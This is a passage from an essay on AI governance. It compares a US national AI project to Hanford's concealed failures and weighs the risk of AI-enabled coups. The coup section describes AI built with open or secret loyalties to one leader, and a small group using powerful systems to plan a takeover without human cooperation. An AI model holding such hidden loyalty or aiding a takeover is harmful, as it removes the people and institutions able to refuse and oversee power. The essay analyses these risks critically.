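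Haste is probably a greater danger than compartments. Aschenbrenner imagines officials deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months because the safety measurements look doubtful, just as they learn that China has stolen the model and is catching up. Officials at wartime Hanford faced a similar choice and put speed ahead of safety. Aschenbrenner points out that competing companies would race each other too. But a government can slow companies down, whereas nobody above the government can make it slow down in a race with another country. He also admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent.

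If the United States built his project, Hanford would be a better guide to its behavior than Chernobyl. The project would probably conceal serious failures for years, for some of the same reasons as the Soviet weapons ministry. The facts would eventually come out through Congress, the courts or a records request, and some of the victims could sue. The other proposals would more likely resemble Browns Ferry or the French nuclear industry, with routine reporting and some official reluctance to alarm people. Eventual disclosure would help less with AI than with plutonium, however, because the systems may be running much of the economy or the army by then.

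### Could control of AI change the regime itself?

This prediction assumes that the United States will still be a democracy when the files come out. Hanford's secrets emerged because elections, courts and newspapers had survived. Bomb factories had done little to threaten those institutions, but advanced AI might threaten them.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI able to do the work of soldiers and officials would make it possible to seize a government without their cooperation. In the past, anyone attempting this needed many people to cooperate, and they could refuse. The AI's builders could make it openly loyal to one leader, or give it a secret loyalty that others fail to detect. A small group could also keep the most powerful systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover. In selectorate theory's terms, the winning coalition would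 shrink, because a leader who can replace generals and tax collectors with machines no longer has to please them.

The danger also comes from the heads of AI companies, whom Davidson and colleagues consider too. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses this risk to argue for a national project. He thinks individual chief executives could become able to overthrow the US government, and he would rather trust institutions that have controlled the armed forces for centuries. He says the American military could already seize power, but laws, courts and generals who would refuse an illegal order restrain it.

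His own argument weakens this reassurance. He says an executive could carry out a coup without the cooperation of the company's employees, because AI would already be doing most of their work. If so, AI could also do the work of the generals, and there might be nobody left in the chain of command to refuse an illegal order.

A government also starts from a stronger position than a company because it already has an army, police and the power to classify information. AI would add to these powers, which no chief executive has. A company that tried to seize power would have to defeat or win over the existing state, and rival companies might have systems nearly as good. This is a reason to keep several developers, as Thierer recommends, but not necessarily to leave them alone. A president and a few friendly executives could combine the powers of government and company, which is close to the fusion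 that Sacks warned about. In November 2026, Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive while holding tens of millions of dollars' worth of the company's shares. The White House denies a conflict of interest, saying that outside institutions manage his investments.

Elections still work so far. That same month, voters gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress, and more than half of those in an exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups have said they will look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. This is good evidence that holding stakes in 41 companies hasn't closed the American political system, but much weaker evidence about how a government would behave if it alone controlled AI able to replace most of its soldiers and officials. The United States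 stayed a democracy while it was the only country with the atomic bomb, from 1945 to 1949, but a government can't use a bomb to read people's mail, write propaganda or arrest anyone.
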